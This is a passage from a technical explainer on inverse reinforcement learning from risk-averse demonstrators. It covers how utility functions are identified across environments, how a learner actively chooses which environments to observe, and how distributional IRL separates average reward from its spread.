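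Observing a demonstrator's choices in several environments can determine its utility function U. Suppose the total reward ranges from 0 to 2, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. The demonstrator can take a sure total of 1, or gamble on getting 2 with probability q and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 2q, so if the demonstrator switches to it at q = 0.7, then U(1) must be 1.4. Each environment with a new q can halve the range of possible switching points, so ten well-chosen environments locate the point to within about 0.001. Repeating this for other sure totals gives the rest of the utility curve.

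The result requires far more than ten environments, because it assumes access to every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. It also assumes that the reward is known and that the same utility applies in every environment. If the learner didn't know the reward for each outcome, it couldn't tell what the demonstrator stood to gain or lose from the gamble.

Lazzati and Metelli recognise that learning the reward and the utility together is the more interesting and difficult problem, and present their work as a step towards it. Since they found that utility makes no difference in deterministic environments, a learner might be able to infer the reward there first, then keep it fixed while inferring the utility from random environments. The driving game did essentially this within each two-second cycle.

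The evidence from people is much more limited. The 15 lab members answered questions about only one environment, and most of them took past earnings into account. When Lazzati and Metelli ran their learning algorithm on those answers, very large steps worked best, which they attribute partly to the large number of utility functions that fitted the data. They tested the algorithm on several environments only with simulated demonstrators. There, much smaller steps could work best, which they attribute to fewer utilities fitting the data. No human data yet show that several environments are enough to pin down a person's utility.

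### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to know which environments to collect them in. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics (transition probabilities and starting states). The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known amount of randomness, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

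The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. For example, if the learner can't tell a high accident cost from a ledge charge, a ledge with a railing is informative because only the charge can affect the choice there.

Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting reward transfers. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst loss from planning with it in any of the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This holds once the learner has cycled through the environments enough times, provided the cycling uses at most half of the demonstrations. Having more environments lengthens the cycling stage but doesn't slow the later improvement. In an environment outside the set, there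 may be an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because parts of the reward don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycling did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. The demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that the reachable squares were all equally good. An environment can therefore be informative even if nobody can do well in it, as with the certain accident at the ledge.

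Active choice had a larger advantage over cycling when some environments were much more alike than others. In another test, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations from ten environments and measured its worst loss in 1,000 new ones. With an uneven set like this, the loss was 0.126 with active choice and 0.196 with cycling. When the ten were all about equally different from one another, the losses were 0.029 and 0.032.

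### When the effective cost changes between environments

The main guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward, apart from the known randomness. Villin and colleagues relax this in an appendix on misspecified experts. The demonstrator may follow a slightly different reward, as long as that same reward explains their behaviour in every available environment. The appendix covers people who are slightly mistaken about the task, or who act more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The bound on the learner's loss then grows by roughly the loss that the demonstrator's behaviour incurs under the true reward.

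This result doesn't cover cautious demonstrators in general, because their effective cost can change from one environment to the next. No single combination of accident cost and ledge charge matches the CVaR walker at all three accident probabilities (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5), and no single weight on being off-centre matches the driver in the crosswind across different wind strengths.

Some cautious demonstrators do have a single effective cost, as the CVaR walker does at ledges with accident probabilities up to 0.1. But the appendix also requires the effective reward to be close to the true one. In a two-step version of the ledge with β = 0.1, this means the effective accident cost can differ from the true cost by only about 2, and the walker's differs by 900. The main guarantee still applies if we treat the effective cost of 1000 as the cost to be learned, so the learner can predict the walker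 at these ledges, but it can't recover the true accident cost.

The rule for choosing environments could also miss those that would expose the problem. In the one-step steering problem, wind adds the same expected cost to every correction, so a risk-neutral driver's behaviour is equally informative at any wind strength. The rule therefore gives the learner no reason to vary the wind, even though the driver's response to it would reveal the caution.

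A simple check is to fit a separate risk-neutral cost in each environment. A risk-neutral driver's fitted weights should agree apart from sampling error, while the cautious driver's rise with the wind. The initial cycling already provides data from every environment. Pooling the data would hide the disagreement by fitting one compromise set of weights, and more demonstrations would only reduce the uncertainty around that compromise.

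### What distributional IRL separates

Most IRL methods assign a single reward to each state and action. Distributional IRL, proposed by Wu and colleagues, instead infers a probability distribution over rewards, so it can separate an action's average reward from the spread of its rewards. It can also represent an action that usually yields a high reward but occasionally fails.

In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent started at the left of a five-by-five grid and could go to either of two goals. One goal gave a random reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the other was more reliable. The agent chose the more reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found that both goals were valuable and that one had a variable reward. A Bayesian method that matched only average rewards didn't recover the variance.

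However, Wu and colleagues choose the risk measure in advance, usually CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, and leave learning it from demonstrations to future work. Different combinations of average, spread and risk measure can still explain the same demonstrations.

The ledge shows how. Suppose a learner describes the cost of the short route by a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and correctly assumes CVaR at α = 0.1. To match the walker's value of 24, it needs

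m + 1.755s = 24.

A mean of 6 with a standard deviation of about 10.3 satisfies this equation and describes a risky route with the correct average cost. A mean of 24 with no spread also satisfies it, but describes a walker who dislikes the ledge. Both fit the walker's choices, as does a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of about 22.6 if the learner assumes α = 0.5 instead.

The learner must therefore rely on its other assumptions, such as its prior and the shape of the distribution. Wu and colleagues say they don't claim that their method recovers a unique true reward.

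An independent measurement of reward could help distinguish risk aversion from cost. Wu and colleagues applied the method to 159 recordings of freely moving mice and compared the inferred rewards with dopamine levels measured simultaneously. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine level was around 0.3. This is some evidence that the inferred rewards reflect something real, but it doesn't test the assumed risk measure.

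### What a richer model costs

A model that includes risk attitude can still assume the wrong one. Wu and colleagues tested their method with different risk measures on the simulated running robot, whose demonstrator was risk-averse under CVaR. The method scored about 3,540 when it assumed CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, and 3,384 with the worst 50%. With the worst 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral, it scored 2,851, about the same as copying the demonstrator's actions. A strongly risk-seeking measure reduced the score to 445. The main comparison gives 3,469 for the method and 3,540 for the demonstrator, so the top score may be a reporting error. Moderate errors in the risk measure did little harm here, but large ones removed the benefit of modelling risk. These scores only measure how well the robot ran, so they don't show whether the inferred rewards were right.

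Greater flexibility also requires more data. The envelope in the driving game could be almost any convex set of distributions over five manoeuvres, and the learner estimated it from only one minute of driving. That minute was enough to improve predictions for most participants but not for participant 9. A one-parameter family such as CVaR would need less data, but it would fit badly if the driver's caution took another form.

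Testing on separate data protects against some of this overfitting. But as in the later driving study, the probabilities of the lead car's actions didn't change for the test, so good predictions don't show that the model has separated risk aversion from cost. In a stronger test, experimenters would make slowdowns more common, tell the drivers, and check whether the model predicts their new behaviour without being refitted.

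Combining evidence from several environments also assumes that people have the same attitude to risk in all of them. The movement experiments by Nagengast and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since most people were cautious when steering a ball but most participants in a later task sought risk. If someone's attitude changes between environments, a single utility function may not explain all of their choices. Lazzati and Metelli measure how poorly a utility function explains the demonstrations by how much expected utility the demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour. If the loss is substantial in at least one environment for every candidate utility function, either the person's attitude has changed or the model of their behaviour is wrong.
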